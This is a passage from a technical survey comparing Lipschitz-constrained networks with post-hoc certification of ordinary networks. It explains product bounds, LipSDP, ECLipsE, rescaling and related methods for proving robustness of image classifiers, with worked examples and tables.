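# Lipschitz networks with tight built-in bounds compared with ordinary networks certified after training

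## What a Lipschitz certificate is, and why multiplying layer norms overestimates sensitivity

The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest factor by which the function can stretch the distance between two inputs. For a neural network, it measures sensitivity. If the constant is 5, an input change of size 0.1 changes the output by at most 0.5. An attacker can often change the class that a trained image classifier assigns to an image by altering the image too slightly to see. Researchers call the altered image an adversarial example. Many defences worked against the attacks known at the time but failed against later ones. A known Lipschitz constant makes it possible to prove that no change below a stated size can alter the prediction, whatever method the attacker uses.

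The Lipschitz constant of a trained network is hard to compute. Multiplying the constants of the network's layers gives an upper bound quickly, but for an ordinary network that bound is usually far too large to prove anything useful. Some researchers therefore design layers for which the product equals the network's true constant or comes close. Others keep ordinary layers and compute a more precise guarantee after training. The two approaches differ in how much robustness they can prove, how much computation the proof takes, and how large a network they can handle.

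### From a Lipschitz constant to a certificate

An image classifier takes the d brightness values that make up an image and returns a score for each class. It predicts the class with the highest score. Two norms are commonly used to measure the size of a change to the image. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the change, the square root of the sum of its squared coordinates. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single coordinate. If every coordinate is brightened by 0.01, the change has an ℓ∞ norm of 0.01 regardless of the image's size, but its ℓ2 norm is 0.01·√d.

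Write F for the function from images to scores. Its Lipschitz constant in a given norm is the smallest number L for which

‖F(x) − F(x′)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖ for all inputs x and x′.

A 1-Lipschitz network is one with L no greater than 1. The margin M at an input is the score of the predicted class minus the highest score of any other class. These two numbers are enough for a guarantee. Suppose an attacker makes a change of ℓ2 norm r. The whole list of scores then moves by at most L·r in Euclidean length. Let the winning score change by a and some rival's score by b, so that a² + b² ≤ L²r². The winner's lead over that rival shrinks by at most |a| + |b|, and under this constraint the sum is largest when the two are equal, which gives √2·L·r. No rival can overtake as long as √2·L·r is smaller than M, so the prediction is safe within

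r = M / (√2 · L) in the ℓ2 norm.

Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama proved the result in this form in *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (2018). If L is instead defined using ℓ∞ distances for both inputs and scores, each score can move independently by up to L·r. The lead can then shrink by up to 2·L·r, so the safe distance is M / (2L).

If a 1-Lipschitz network gives an image the scores 2.0 for cat, 1.5 for dog and 0.3 for truck, the margin is 0.5, and the ℓ2 formula gives a certified radius of 0.5 / 1.414, or about 0.35. If the network's owner knows only that L is at most 20, the same formula gives about 0.018. The certified radius is then 20 times smaller, even though the network's actual robustness is the same.

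Such a distance, proved for one input, is a certified radius. Certified accuracy at a given radius is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and for which the proof reaches that radius. Clean accuracy is the share classified correctly with no attacker. Certified accuracy is a lower limit on real robustness, since an input without a proof may still be safe. It counts only correct answers because a stable prediction can still be wrong, and *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) points out that a certificate establishes only stability.

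A large margin does not by itself show that a classifier is robust. Brau and colleagues plot the margin around one CIFAR-10 image for two classifiers. In an ordinary ResNet-56, a standard deep image network, the margin starts at 10.2 and falls to zero within an ℓ2 distance of about 0.07, an average slope of nearly 150. A 1-Lipschitz model certifies the same image out to a distance of about 0.24.

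*Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018) instead skips the √2 and directly bounds the Lipschitz constant of the difference between two scores. This is never worse when the constant is exact, because the √2 allows for the least favourable way two scores could move.

### Datasets, radii and the change of norm

Nearly all the published comparisons use four image datasets, with brightness scaled from 0 to 1. An ℓ∞ radius of 2/255 therefore means that every coordinate can change at once by up to two steps on the usual 0–255 brightness scale.

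| Dataset | Content | Coordinates d | Classes | Usual ℓ2 radius | Usual ℓ∞ radii |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | handwritten digits, 28×28, grey | 784 | 10 | 1.58 | 0.1 and 0.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | small photographs, 32×32, colour | 3,072 | 10 | 36/255 | 2/255 and 8/255 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | photographs, 64×64, colour | 12,288 | 200 | 36/255 | 1/255 |
| ImageNet | photographs, usually cropped to 224×224, colour | 150,528 | 1,000 | 36/255 | 1/255 |

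The larger ℓ∞ radii for MNIST and CIFAR-10 come from *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), a paper on training against attacks. The ℓ2 radii come from *Scaling provable adversarial defenses* (2018), which chose them so that the ℓ2 ball would have roughly the same volume as an ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.1 on MNIST and 2/255 on CIFAR-10. It converts by multiplying the ℓ∞ radius by √(d/π), which gives 1.58 for MNIST. For CIFAR-10, the formula gives the 36/255 still in use only if d counts the 1,024 pixels. Counting all 3,072 colour values would give about 63/255.

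Giving an ℓ2 ball and an ℓ∞ ball the same volume does not make results for the two norms comparable. *Robust Neural Networks using Randomized Adversarial Training* (2019) proves that the fraction of volume two such balls share goes to zero as the dimension d grows, and that it is already negligible for MNIST, so the balls contain almost entirely different attacks.

A guarantee in one norm carries over to another only if the ball it covers contains the other norm's ball. If no coordinate changes by more than ε, the ℓ2 norm of the change is at most ε√d, so the ℓ∞ ball of radius ε lies inside the ℓ2 ball of radius ε√d. On CIFAR-10, √d is about 55.4, so a guarantee against ℓ∞ changes of 2/255 needs an ℓ2 radius of about 111/255, three times the usual one. The opposite conversion is worse, because an ℓ∞ guarantee at 2/255 covers all ℓ2 changes only up to 2/255.

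Converting an ℓ2 guarantee into an ℓ∞ one can still work well. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) did this in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, using randomized smoothing. This third approach to certification takes a vote over many noisy copies of the input, and its guarantees hold only with high probability. They reached 68.2% certified accuracy at ℓ∞ radius 2/255 on CIFAR-10, ahead of the methods of that time that targeted ℓ∞ directly. *Provable robustness against all adversarial $l_p$-perturbations for $p\geq 1$* (2019) shows the opposite conversion failing. For MNIST models trained to be provably robust in ℓ∞, the verifier could not rule out ℓ2 attacks on more than 99% of test inputs, although actual ℓ2 attacks succeeded on few of them. A certified accuracy therefore means very little without its norm and radius, and comparing rankings across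 norms is even less informative.

### The product bound

Lipschitz constants multiply when functions follow one another. If a function g acts on the output of f, then

‖g(f(x)) − g(f(x′))‖ ≤ Lip(g) · ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ Lip(g) · Lip(f) · ‖x − x′‖,

where Lip stands for the Lipschitz constant. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, give the short proof for any ℓp norm. An ordinary network alternates linear layers, which compute Wx + b from a weight matrix W and a bias b, with activation functions such as ReLU(x) = max(x, 0). The bias cancels in any difference of outputs, so the constant of a linear layer is the norm of W. In ℓ2 this is the largest singular value of W, also known as its spectral norm. In ℓ∞ it is the largest row total, with all entries taken as positive. ReLU has constant 1 in either norm. The product bound for a network with K linear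 layers is then

L ≤ ‖W₁‖ · ‖W₂‖ · … · ‖W_K‖.

The product of the layers' spectral norms takes little computation even for large networks, because a few rounds of multiplying a vector by a matrix and its transpose (the power method) approximate each norm. Brau and colleagues warn that the power method approaches the norm from below, so stopping it too early gives a constant that is too small and radii that are too large.

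The bound is always valid, but it can be far above the truth, and two tiny networks are enough to show why. Each takes a single number and has two hidden neurons, ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x). Adding the neurons gives the absolute value:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

Subtracting them returns the input:

x = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x).

Neither function has a slope steeper than 1, so the true constant is 1 for both. The first weight matrix is the column (1, −1) and the second is the row (1, 1) or (1, −1). In ℓ2 each matrix has norm √2, and in ℓ∞ the norms are 1 and 2, so the product bound is 2 either way. The bound is too large because ReLU(x) is active only for positive x and ReLU(−x) only for negative x, but the product is calculated as if both could contribute fully at the same input.

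A natural refinement considers the layers jointly, trying every on–off combination of the hidden neurons and taking the steepest slope as the bound. This helps with only one of the two networks. For |x|, the combinations give slopes of 1, −1 and 0, the last with both neurons on, so the refined bound is exactly 1. For x = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), switching both neurons on gives a slope of 2, so the refined bound is no better than the product. No input switches both neurons on, but the method can't rule that combination out without looking at actual inputs. In *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples*, Huster, Chiang and Chadha (2018) used the absolute value as their example of a loose product and found the same weakness in the refined bound on another small network.

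Huster and colleagues also proved that no network of linear and ReLU layers can express |x| with an ℓ∞ product bound below 2, even though its slope is never steeper than 1. Their proof follows the output of a ReLU network along a straight line through its input space. If the network's ℓ∞ product bound is k, the sizes of all the changes in slope, plus the sizes of the slopes at the two far ends, add up to at most 2k. For |x|, the slope changes by 2, from −1 to 1, and the ends contribute 1 each. The total is 4, so k must be at least 2. The identity function, by contrast, can be expressed with a product bound of 1, using a single linear layer of weight 1. Penalising the product during training therefore also penalises useful functions such as |x|.

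The error can be much larger than a factor of 2. Kuang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias*, give the example

y = ReLU(1000x), z = ReLU(−1000y).

The product bound is 1,000,000. But y is never negative, so the second neuron never switches on, z is always 0, and the true constant is 0. Kuang and colleagues call this a dead neuron. They also note that dividing the weights entering a ReLU neuron by any positive number and multiplying the weights leaving it by the same number doesn't change the function. Every ReLU network therefore has equivalent versions with arbitrarily large product bounds.

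The error compounds with depth. Ten copies of the identity network in a row still compute x, but their product bound is 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, explain how the error arises in trained networks. Every matrix has an input direction that it stretches most, and it maps that direction to an output direction. The ℓ2 product is exact only if each activation function carries the most-stretched output of one layer onto the input direction that the next layer stretches most. ReLU can only keep coordinates or set them to zero, so in practice the directions don't line up. In an idealised case, with random directions and one dominant stretch per layer, Scaman and Virmaux show that each activation shrinks the true effect by a factor of about π. Five linear layers have four activations between them, so the product is roughly 100 times too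 large.

Their measurements show the same pattern. They trained networks with 20 neurons per layer on a problem with two input coordinates, where a grid search comes close to the true Lipschitz constant. With four layers, the product bound was 33 and the grid search found 6.6; with ten layers, the figures were 19,248 and 17. For AlexNet, an influential image network from 2012, the product bound was 36 million. With that bound, an image would need a margin of about seven million to be certified at the usual radius of 36/255.

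### Three gaps between the bound and the boundary

Even if the product of the layer norms equalled the network's global Lipschitz constant, the certified radius could still be too small. The global constant covers every possible input, including inputs nowhere near the image in question. The local Lipschitz constant covers only a neighbourhood of one input and can be much smaller. For example, a two-class classifier might decide by the sign of the score x + 99·ReLU(x − 10), in which case the certified radius is the size of the score divided by the Lipschitz constant. The score's slope is 1 below x = 10 and 100 above. At x = 2 the score is 2, and the decision boundary is at x = 0, a distance of 2 away. The global constant of 100 gives a certified radius of only 0.02, while the local constant of 1 gives the full distance of 2.

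Even the local constant can understate a network's robustness, because it measures how steep the function gets but not whether the steep part leads to a different class. For example, the score |x| + 1 is positive everywhere, so no change to x can flip the prediction. Yet at x = 0, the true constant of 1 certifies a radius of only 1, and the product bound of 2 certifies 0.5.

Tsuzuku and colleagues estimated all three gaps for a small convolutional network on MNIST, both with ordinary training and with their own method, which builds the product-based certificate into the training loss. Each number is the factor by which a step understates robustness.

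| Gap | Ordinary training | Lipschitz-margin training |
|---|---|---|
| Product bound against true global constant | 39.9 | 1.42 |
| Global against local constant | 1.13 | 1.02 |
| Lipschitz certificate against distance to the boundary | 1.82 | 1.15 |

These figures are estimates, because they use the steepest slopes a search could find in place of the true Lipschitz constants, and the closest adversarial example an attack could find in place of the decision boundary. In the ordinary network, the median certified radius was 0.012, while the attack typically needed a change of 0.97. Almost all of that eightyfold difference came from multiplying the layer norms. Training against the bound raised the median certified radius to 1.02.

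A layer design that makes the product exact removes the largest item in the table but does not by itself reduce the other two. *Limitations of Piecewise Linearity for Efficient Robustness Certification* (2023) states the resulting worry that certification by a global constant looks fundamentally underpowered. It also gives the usual reply that training can steer the network towards functions for which the global constant is good enough. Huster and colleagues give this reply some theoretical support. They show that if examples of different classes always lie more than c apart, some function with Lipschitz constant 2/c classifies them all correctly and is robust within a distance of c/2 of each. For 95% of the images in MNIST and CIFAR-10, the nearest image of another class is at least 4.06 and 4.58 away in ℓ2, respectively. Radii above 2 are therefore possible in principle for those images,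 more than ten times the usual 36/255 on CIFAR-10. However, the function in the proof memorises the data and would probably do badly on new images. So a single global constant does not rule out strong certificates, but the proof gives no way to learn a function that achieves them.

### Why nobody just computes the constant

Scaman and Virmaux proved that computing the exact ℓ2 constant is NP-hard, even for a ReLU network with two linear layers. A fast algorithm for every such network would yield fast algorithms for many problems that computer scientists believe have none. The difficulty already appears in the two small examples, because n hidden neurons have 2ⁿ on–off combinations and any of them may be the steepest.

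Even approximating the Lipschitz constant is hard in the worst case. *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* (2020) shows that in the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms it is hard to approximate the constant even within a factor that grows almost in proportion to the input dimension. According to *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025), approximating it within any factor is NP-hard for three-layer ReLU networks.

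All of these results concern worst-case networks, and the two remedies respond to that in opposite ways. Tight-by-construction networks avoid the hard cases by restricting the layers, for instance to orthogonal ones that preserve the Euclidean length of every input, so that the product bound equals or nearly equals the true constant. Certifying an image then takes one ordinary run of the network and a division. The drawbacks are the extra work in training and any accuracy lost to the restriction.

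Post-hoc certification uses ordinary layers and does the extra computation after training. *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) applied semidefinite programming, a form of convex optimisation, to deep networks to get a tighter bound on the global Lipschitz constant. Mixed-integer programming can find a local constant exactly on small networks, and methods that need less computation bound it from above. Branch-and-bound verifiers can do without Lipschitz constants. They check whether any change within the radius alters the prediction, splitting the problem into cases until they have settled each one. In principle this search closes all three gaps, but it must be rerun for every image, and its running time can grow exponentially with the number of neurons.

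## Semidefinite bounds computed after training: LipSDP and its faster successors

Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues published the semidefinite method LipSDP in 2019. It computes an upper bound on a trained network's global ℓ2 Lipschitz constant from the network's weights. The bound is never worse than the product of the layer norms and is often far better. LipSDP runs once per network, so certifying an image afterwards takes no more computation than with the product bound. Most later researchers in this line keep the LipSDP condition and look for ways to satisfy it with less computation.

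### The slope inequality

Take a single ReLU neuron and two different inputs to it. Let Δu be the difference between the inputs and Δz the difference between the outputs. ReLU never reverses a change and never enlarges one, so Δz lies somewhere between 0 and Δu. One quadratic inequality expresses this:

Δz · (Δu − Δz) ≥ 0.

The product bound uses only half of this information, that Δz is no larger in magnitude than Δu. Kuang and colleagues illustrate the value of the other half with the function σ(μx) − σ(λx), where σ is an activation function and μ > λ > 0. If the slope of σ could be anything between −1 and 1, the changes in the two terms could add, and the best available bound would be μ + λ. Because the slope is between 0 and 1, the change in the second term can only offset the change in the first, so the bound falls to μ. With μ = 3 and λ = 2, the bound is 3 instead of 5.

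LipSDP's entire gain over the product bound comes from restricting activation slopes to between 0 and 1. Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin (2025), in *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks*, show that if the activations are only assumed to be 1-Lipschitz, the semidefinite problem can split into one independent problem per layer. Each layer's solution is its squared spectral norm, so the result is the product bound again. Sigmoid and tanh also have slopes between 0 and 1, so LipSDP covers them too.

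### The matrix condition for one hidden layer

A ReLU network with one hidden layer computes F(x) = W₂·ReLU(W₁x + b₁) + b₂. If two inputs differ by Δx, the inputs to the hidden neurons differ by Δu = W₁Δx, because b₁ cancels. If the outputs of the hidden neurons differ by Δz, the outputs of the network differ by W₂Δz, because b₂ cancels.

The aim is to find the smallest number ρ for which ‖W₂Δz‖² ≤ ρ‖Δx‖² always holds, since √ρ is then a Lipschitz bound. LipSDP gives each hidden neuron i a multiplier λᵢ ≥ 0 and looks for multipliers that satisfy

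ρ‖Δx‖² − ‖W₂Δz‖² ≥ 2 · Σ λᵢ Δzᵢ(Δuᵢ − Δzᵢ) for all Δx and Δz.

For any change that the network can actually produce, every term on the right is zero or positive. The left side is then also at least zero, which is the guarantee. The inequality has to hold for all pairs Δx and Δz, including pairs that no network could produce, and that makes it checkable. Moving everything to the left gives a quadratic expression in Δx and Δz, and such an expression is never negative exactly when its matrix has no negative eigenvalues. Written in blocks, with a semicolon between the two rows, the condition is

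[ ρI , −W₁ᵀΛ ; −ΛW₁ , 2Λ − W₂ᵀW₂ ] ⪰ 0,

where I is the identity matrix, Λ is the diagonal matrix of the multipliers and "⪰ 0" means "has no negative eigenvalues". The weights are fixed numbers after training, so the unknowns ρ and λᵢ enter the matrix only linearly. Minimising ρ under such a condition is a semidefinite program, which standard software solves to the global optimum.

The optimum is the smallest ρ that this argument can prove, which may exceed the square of the true Lipschitz constant. *Convex training of Lipschitz-regularized shallow neural networks* (2026) likewise notes that the condition is sufficient for a Lipschitz bound but not necessary.

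### Two examples by hand

The functions |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) and x = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) both have a true Lipschitz constant of 1 and a product bound of 2, and both are small enough to solve on paper. Let a be the change in x, and let p and q be the resulting changes in the outputs of the two neurons. A single multiplier λ is enough for both neurons.

For |x|, the output changes by p + q, and the condition reads

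ρa² − 2λa(p − q) + 2λ(p² + q²) − (p + q)² ≥ 0.

With λ = 1 and ρ = 1, the left side simplifies to (a − p + q)², which is never negative. LipSDP therefore proves a bound of 1, which is exact.

For x = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), the output changes by p − q, so the last term becomes (p − q)². With λ = 2 and ρ = 4, the left side equals (2a − p + q)² + 2(p + q)², which is again never negative. The bound is therefore √4 = 2, the same as the product.

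No other multipliers would give a tighter bound. Suppose x rises by 1, the first neuron's output rises by 1 and the second neuron's output falls by 1. Each neuron on its own satisfies the slope inequality, because its output changes by as much as its input. The network's output changes by 2. LipSDP's bound must cover this case, even though the case would require both neurons to be active at the same x, which never happens.

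In any ReLU network, every on–off combination of the neurons also satisfies all the slope inequalities, whether or not some input produces it. LipSDP's bound can therefore never be tighter than the refined bound that tries all combinations, though LipSDP avoids trying them one by one. For the dead neuron z = ReLU(−1000·ReLU(1000x)), LipSDP returns 1,000,000, the same as the product bound, while the true constant is 0.

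### What the missing biases cost

The second example has a twin with the same weights and different biases:

ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(1 − x).

Between −1 and 1, both neurons are active and the function equals 2x, so its true Lipschitz constant is 2. The matrix condition contains no biases, so it is identical for the two networks. Any valid method that uses only the weights must therefore give a bound of at least 2 for both, which makes the bound loose for the identity function.

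Kuang and colleagues prove that this loss of tightness can grow with the width of the layer. They construct ReLU and tanh networks with one input, d hidden neurons and one output. The product bound of these networks grows in proportion to d, and changing only the biases moves the true Lipschitz constant from 0 to a value that also grows in proportion to d.

Their ReLU example adds d/2 copies of ReLU(x + b) with a plus sign and d/2 with a minus sign. If all the biases are equal, the copies cancel and the function is constantly 0. If the plus group has bias −1 and the minus group has bias 1, only the minus group is active between −1 and 1, and the slope there is −d/2. In both cases the product bound is d, and solving LipSDP's matrix condition gives d/2. For 100 neurons, LipSDP returns 50, which is correct for the second choice of biases, but the true Lipschitz constant for the first is 0. Kuang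 and colleagues conclude that ignoring the biases can loosen the bound by a factor of order d in each layer, and that these factors compound in deep networks.

This is a worst-case result about networks built for the purpose. It doesn't tell how much trained networks lose.

### How many multipliers

With more hidden layers, the argument stays the same, but the matrix grows to cover all the neurons at once. Syed and Hu (2025), in *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, point out that the product bound is one solution of this larger condition, obtained by giving every neuron in layer k the multiplier 1/(‖W₁‖² · … · ‖W_k‖²). Since LipSDP searches over all permitted multipliers, its bound can't be larger than the product bound.

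The method has three versions, which differ in how many multipliers they use.

| Version | Multipliers | Number for two hidden layers of 100 neurons | Resulting bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| LipSDP-Network | one per neuron and one per pair of neurons | 20,100 | not always valid |
| LipSDP-Neuron | one per neuron | 200 | tightest valid version |
| LipSDP-Layer | one per layer | 2 | valid but often looser |

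LipSDP-Network seemed to be the most precise version until other researchers found counterexamples, which is why Abdeen and colleagues restrict Λ to a diagonal matrix. Coupling two neurons means applying the slope inequality to the difference between them, and this can fail. If the inputs of an active neuron and an inactive one both rise by 1, the coupled inequality would require their outputs to change equally, but one output rises by 1 and the other stays at 0. A bound that relies on the coupled inequality can therefore fall below the true constant, so a certificate based on it is not valid.

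In later papers, "LipSDP" therefore usually refers to LipSDP-Neuron. Syed and Hu describe it as the least conservative bound available with guaranteed polynomial running time, but it can still be slow to compute. According to Abdeen and colleagues, the running time of a semidefinite step of this kind grows with the cube of the number of neurons, so doubling the width of every layer makes it about eight times slower. LipSDP-Layer has far fewer unknowns but still involves the large matrix.

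Abdeen and colleagues scale to ImageNet networks by projecting each layer's semidefinite condition onto a random low-dimensional subspace, though they do this to control the Lipschitz constant during training. The projection can miss a negative eigenvalue, so a layer can pass the projected test and still fail the full one.

### ECLipsE: one layer at a time

ECLipsE (2024) replaces the large matrix with a chain of small ones. The product bound in effect passes a ball of possible changes through the network and multiplies its radius by the norm of each layer. ECLipsE passes an ellipsoid instead. A layer that stretches one direction much more than another produces a long, thin ellipsoid. Unlike a ball, the ellipsoid records which direction was stretched, so the bound can account for the next layer shrinking that direction.

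In the version that Syed and Hu give, a matrix M_k describes the ellipsoid that enters layer k. The chain starts from M₁ = I, an ordinary ball, and continues with

M_{k+1} = 2Λ_k − Λ_k W_k M_k⁻¹ W_kᵀ Λ_k.

The slope inequality guarantees that the change leaving layer k, measured with M_{k+1}, is never larger than the change entering it, measured with M_k. Chaining these inequalities from the first hidden layer to the last bounds the change that reaches the output layer, whose weight matrix is W. The Lipschitz bound is then the square root of the largest eigenvalue of W M⁻¹ Wᵀ, where M is the last matrix in the chain.

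For fixed multipliers, checking the chain is equivalent to checking the large matrix. However, ECLipsE does not choose all the multipliers jointly. It solves a small semidefinite program for each layer in turn, so computation grows only linearly with depth, but a choice that looks best at layer 3 may lead to a worse result at layer 7.

In *Lipschitz constant estimation for general neural network architectures using control tools*, Pauli, Gramlich and Allgöwer (2024) use a similar recursion. They treat a network as a dynamical system, with each layer as one time step, and extend the semidefinite bound to the convolution and pooling layers of image classifiers.

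### Bounds without a semidefinite solver

ECLipsE-Fast replaces the small programs with a formula. It gives all neurons in layer k the same multiplier, 1 divided by the largest eigenvalue of W_k M_k⁻¹ W_kᵀ. The power method can compute this eigenvalue, so ECLipsE-Fast needs about as much computation as the product bound.

On |x|, ECLipsE-Fast gives a bound of √2, about 1.41, between the product bound of 2 and the exact value of 1. The bound is loose because the formula sets the hidden layer's multiplier without using the output layer. Syed and Hu identify this as a general source of looseness and multiply the formula by an adjustable factor c between 0 and 2, where c = 1 gives ECLipsE-Fast. On |x|, the bound becomes √(2/c), which approaches the exact value as c approaches 2. The best c depends on the layers that follow. For x = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), which has the same hidden layer, c = 1 is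 best and gives a bound of 2.

Syed and Hu also derive formulas that use sums of matrix entries in place of an eigenvalue, and one that shifts the matrix before taking its eigenvalue. They can't tell in advance which formula will be tightest for a given network, but every formula gives a valid bound, so one can compute several and keep the smallest. In their experiments, this consistently improved on ECLipsE-Fast.

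A different shortcut splits the activation function itself. ReLU(u) equals u/2 + |u|/2, and the first half is linear. In a network with one hidden layer, the linear halves merge into the single matrix ½W₂W₁, and only the remainder needs a product of norms:

L ≤ ½‖W₂W₁‖ + ½‖W₂‖·‖W₁‖.

*Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization*, a 2023 paper, introduced this bound for deep networks under the name LipLT and used it inside the training loss, where a cheap formula matters more than the last bit of precision. *Provable Bounds on the Hessian of Neural Networks* (2024) places the technique between the product bound and LipSDP. On the small examples, it does as well as LipSDP:

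| Network | True constant | Product bound | ECLipsE-Fast | LipLT | LipSDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| \|x\| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) | 1 | 2 | 1.41 | 1 | 1 |
| x = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 100 neurons that cancel | 0 | 100 | 70.7 | 50 | 50 |

The last two columns agree because these networks are very symmetric. No method gives a bound below LipSDP's in any row, and the closed-form bounds of Syed and Hu can't do so for any network, because each corresponds to one particular choice of LipSDP's multipliers.

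### The same optimum from an eigenvalue problem

EP-LipSDP computes the same bound as LipSDP by a different method, which Wang, Seiler and colleagues (2026) describe in *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* as an eigenvalue problem with the same optimal value. The general idea is to replace the strict matrix condition with a penalty for violating it. The method then minimises ρ plus a penalty proportional to the size of the matrix's most negative eigenvalue, if there is one. When the penalty is large enough, violating the condition cannot bring this sum below the original minimum, so the minimum stays the same.

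This lets the user replace a semidefinite solver, which handles the whole matrix at every step, with gradient methods like those used to train networks. These methods need only one extreme eigenvalue per step, which repeated multiplication by the matrix can approximate. If the penalty is heavy enough and the eigenvalue is accurate, stopping early in principle still gives a valid, though looser, bound on the squared Lipschitz constant, because the penalised value is never below its minimum, which is itself a valid bound.

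### Bringing the biases back

Like LipSDP, all these methods ignore biases. One way around this is to restrict the inputs. If x lies between 1 and 3, the neuron ReLU(x) is always active and ReLU(−x) never is. Their slopes are therefore exactly 1 and 0, and LipSDP's bound for x = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) drops from 2 to the true value of 1. In a larger network, the biases then affect the bound because they help determine which neurons can switch within the region. *AC Power Flow Contingency Analysis Using a Single Deep Neural Network* (2026) tightens slope limits in this way for a network that predicts the state of an electricity grid.

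*ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, by Xu and Sivaranjani, builds such limits into the layer-by-layer method, with separate limits for every neuron. The resulting bounds are much tighter than global ones and approach the network's exact local slope as the region shrinks. But each bound holds only inside its region, so certifying a test set takes a new computation for every image, which gives up the main practical advantage of a global constant.

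Biertümpfel, Hu and Seiler try to improve the global bound itself in *Lipschitz Bounds for Neural Networks Using a Two-Copy Linear Fractional Transformation* (October 2026). Kuang and colleagues describe the method as an exponential-time algorithm wrapped around a semidefinite program, which reduces some of the weaknesses they identify, such as ignoring biases and dead neurons. LipSDP uses only the differences between two runs of a network. Two full copies would also retain the values at which those differences occur, which the biases affect. The exponential running time is a serious limit, but the exact constant is NP-hard to compute, so no polynomial-time method is likely to compute it exactly.

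### How much a simple rescaling achieves

Part of what LipSDP corrects has nothing to do with how the neurons interact. Take the network

0.1·ReLU(10x₁) + ReLU(x₂).

The network 0.1 ReLU(10x₁) + ReLU(x₂) has layer norms 10 and 1.005, so its product bound is 10.05. Dividing the first neuron's incoming weight by 10 and multiplying its outgoing weight by 10 gives the same function, written as ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂). The layer norms are then 1 and √2, and their product is 1.41, the true Lipschitz constant. The first bound was larger only because the weights were unevenly distributed between the two layers.

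LipSDP-Neuron returns the same bound for both versions, because each neuron's multiplier can absorb that neuron's scale. LipSDP-Layer has only one multiplier for the whole layer, so it can't do this. But rescaling can't replace the slope inequality, since no rescaling brings the product below 2 for |x|.

Kuang and colleagues measured how much of the improvement rescaling alone can achieve on a trained network. They used ordinary training to bring a ReLU network to 97% test accuracy on MNIST. The network had 784 inputs, two hidden layers of 100 neurons each, and 10 outputs. They then computed the product bound and the ECLipsE bound, and separately searched for the rescaling of the 200 hidden neurons that minimizes the product.

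| Method | Lipschitz bound | Time | Certified radius compared with the product bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product bound | 26.78 | not stated | 1 |
| Product bound after rescaling | 21.94 | 31 s | 1.22 times |
| ECLipsE | 17.88 | 4 min 46 s | 1.50 times |

Kuang and colleagues didn't run LipSDP but expected it to take several times longer than ECLipsE. Rescaling lowered the bound by 4.84 and ECLipsE lowered it by 8.90, so they attribute more than half of the semidefinite method's advantage to rescaling, which takes about a tenth of the running time. Measured by the factor gained, which determines the certified radius, rescaling's share is just under half. They add that the difference almost disappears in other settings, for example when an adaptive optimiser trains the network.

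A specialised implementation of ECLipsE could run faster than the one Kuang and colleagues wrote, which uses a general-purpose solver with a very strict tolerance. The comparison also covers only one network. Still, nearly five minutes is a long time for 200 hidden neurons. Training took about as long, and image classifiers are usually far larger. Syed and Hu describe scaling LipSDP to very large networks as an open question.

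### From a tighter bound to certified accuracy

Kuang and colleagues report no certified accuracy for this network, and there seems to be no direct measurement for a comparable one. But the radius formula gives an idea of what to expect. To be certified at the usual ℓ2 radius for MNIST, 1.58, an image needs a margin of 1.58 · √2 · L, which is about 60 with the product bound, 49 after rescaling and 40 with ECLipsE.

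A margin of 40 is very large for an ordinarily trained network. The usual training loss turns scores into probabilities, and a margin of 40 means odds of more than 10¹⁷ to 1 in favour of the predicted class, far more confidence than 97% accuracy requires. Kuang and colleagues also describe their inputs as normalised. If this means that they divided MNIST brightness by its standard deviation of about 0.31, as is common, the margins would have to be roughly three times larger. ECLipsE could hardly make a visible difference at a radius of 1.58, but it could at much smaller radii, where many images have margins close to the threshold.

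Measurements by Tsuzuku and colleagues on a small convolutional MNIST network support the same conclusion. A bound 1.5 times tighter would raise the median certified radius of their ordinarily trained network from 0.012 to 0.018. Even the exact global Lipschitz constant would raise it only to about 0.48, less than a third of the usual radius. Training with the product bound in the loss gave a median certified radius more than twice as large as 0.48, without a semidefinite program.

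Semidefinite bounds can improve on the product much more in deep networks, where the product can be too large by many orders of magnitude. Kuang and colleagues cite a case from the original LipSDP paper in which it was too large by a factor of more than 10²⁰. But even a greatly improved bound can be too loose to be useful. For AlexNet, a bound 1,000 times tighter than the product would still require a margin of about 7,000 at radius 36/255.

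The matrix condition has influenced certified accuracy more as a tool for designing networks than as a way to compute bounds after training. Several layers that make a network 1-Lipschitz by construction come from solving the condition in advance, so that every setting of the weights satisfies it and no solver has to run after training.

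## Exact and local Lipschitz constants: LipMIP and training with local bounds

LipSDP gives a bound of 2 for the identity function, written as x = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), because it must cover the case where both neurons are active, which no input produces. Excluding such cases requires tracking the input as well as the slopes. Jordan and Dimakis do this in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* with LipMIP, an algorithm that finds the exact Lipschitz constant of a small ReLU network over a bounded region. If the region is a neighbourhood of one image, the result is that image's local constant.

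### Turning a network into a mixed-integer program

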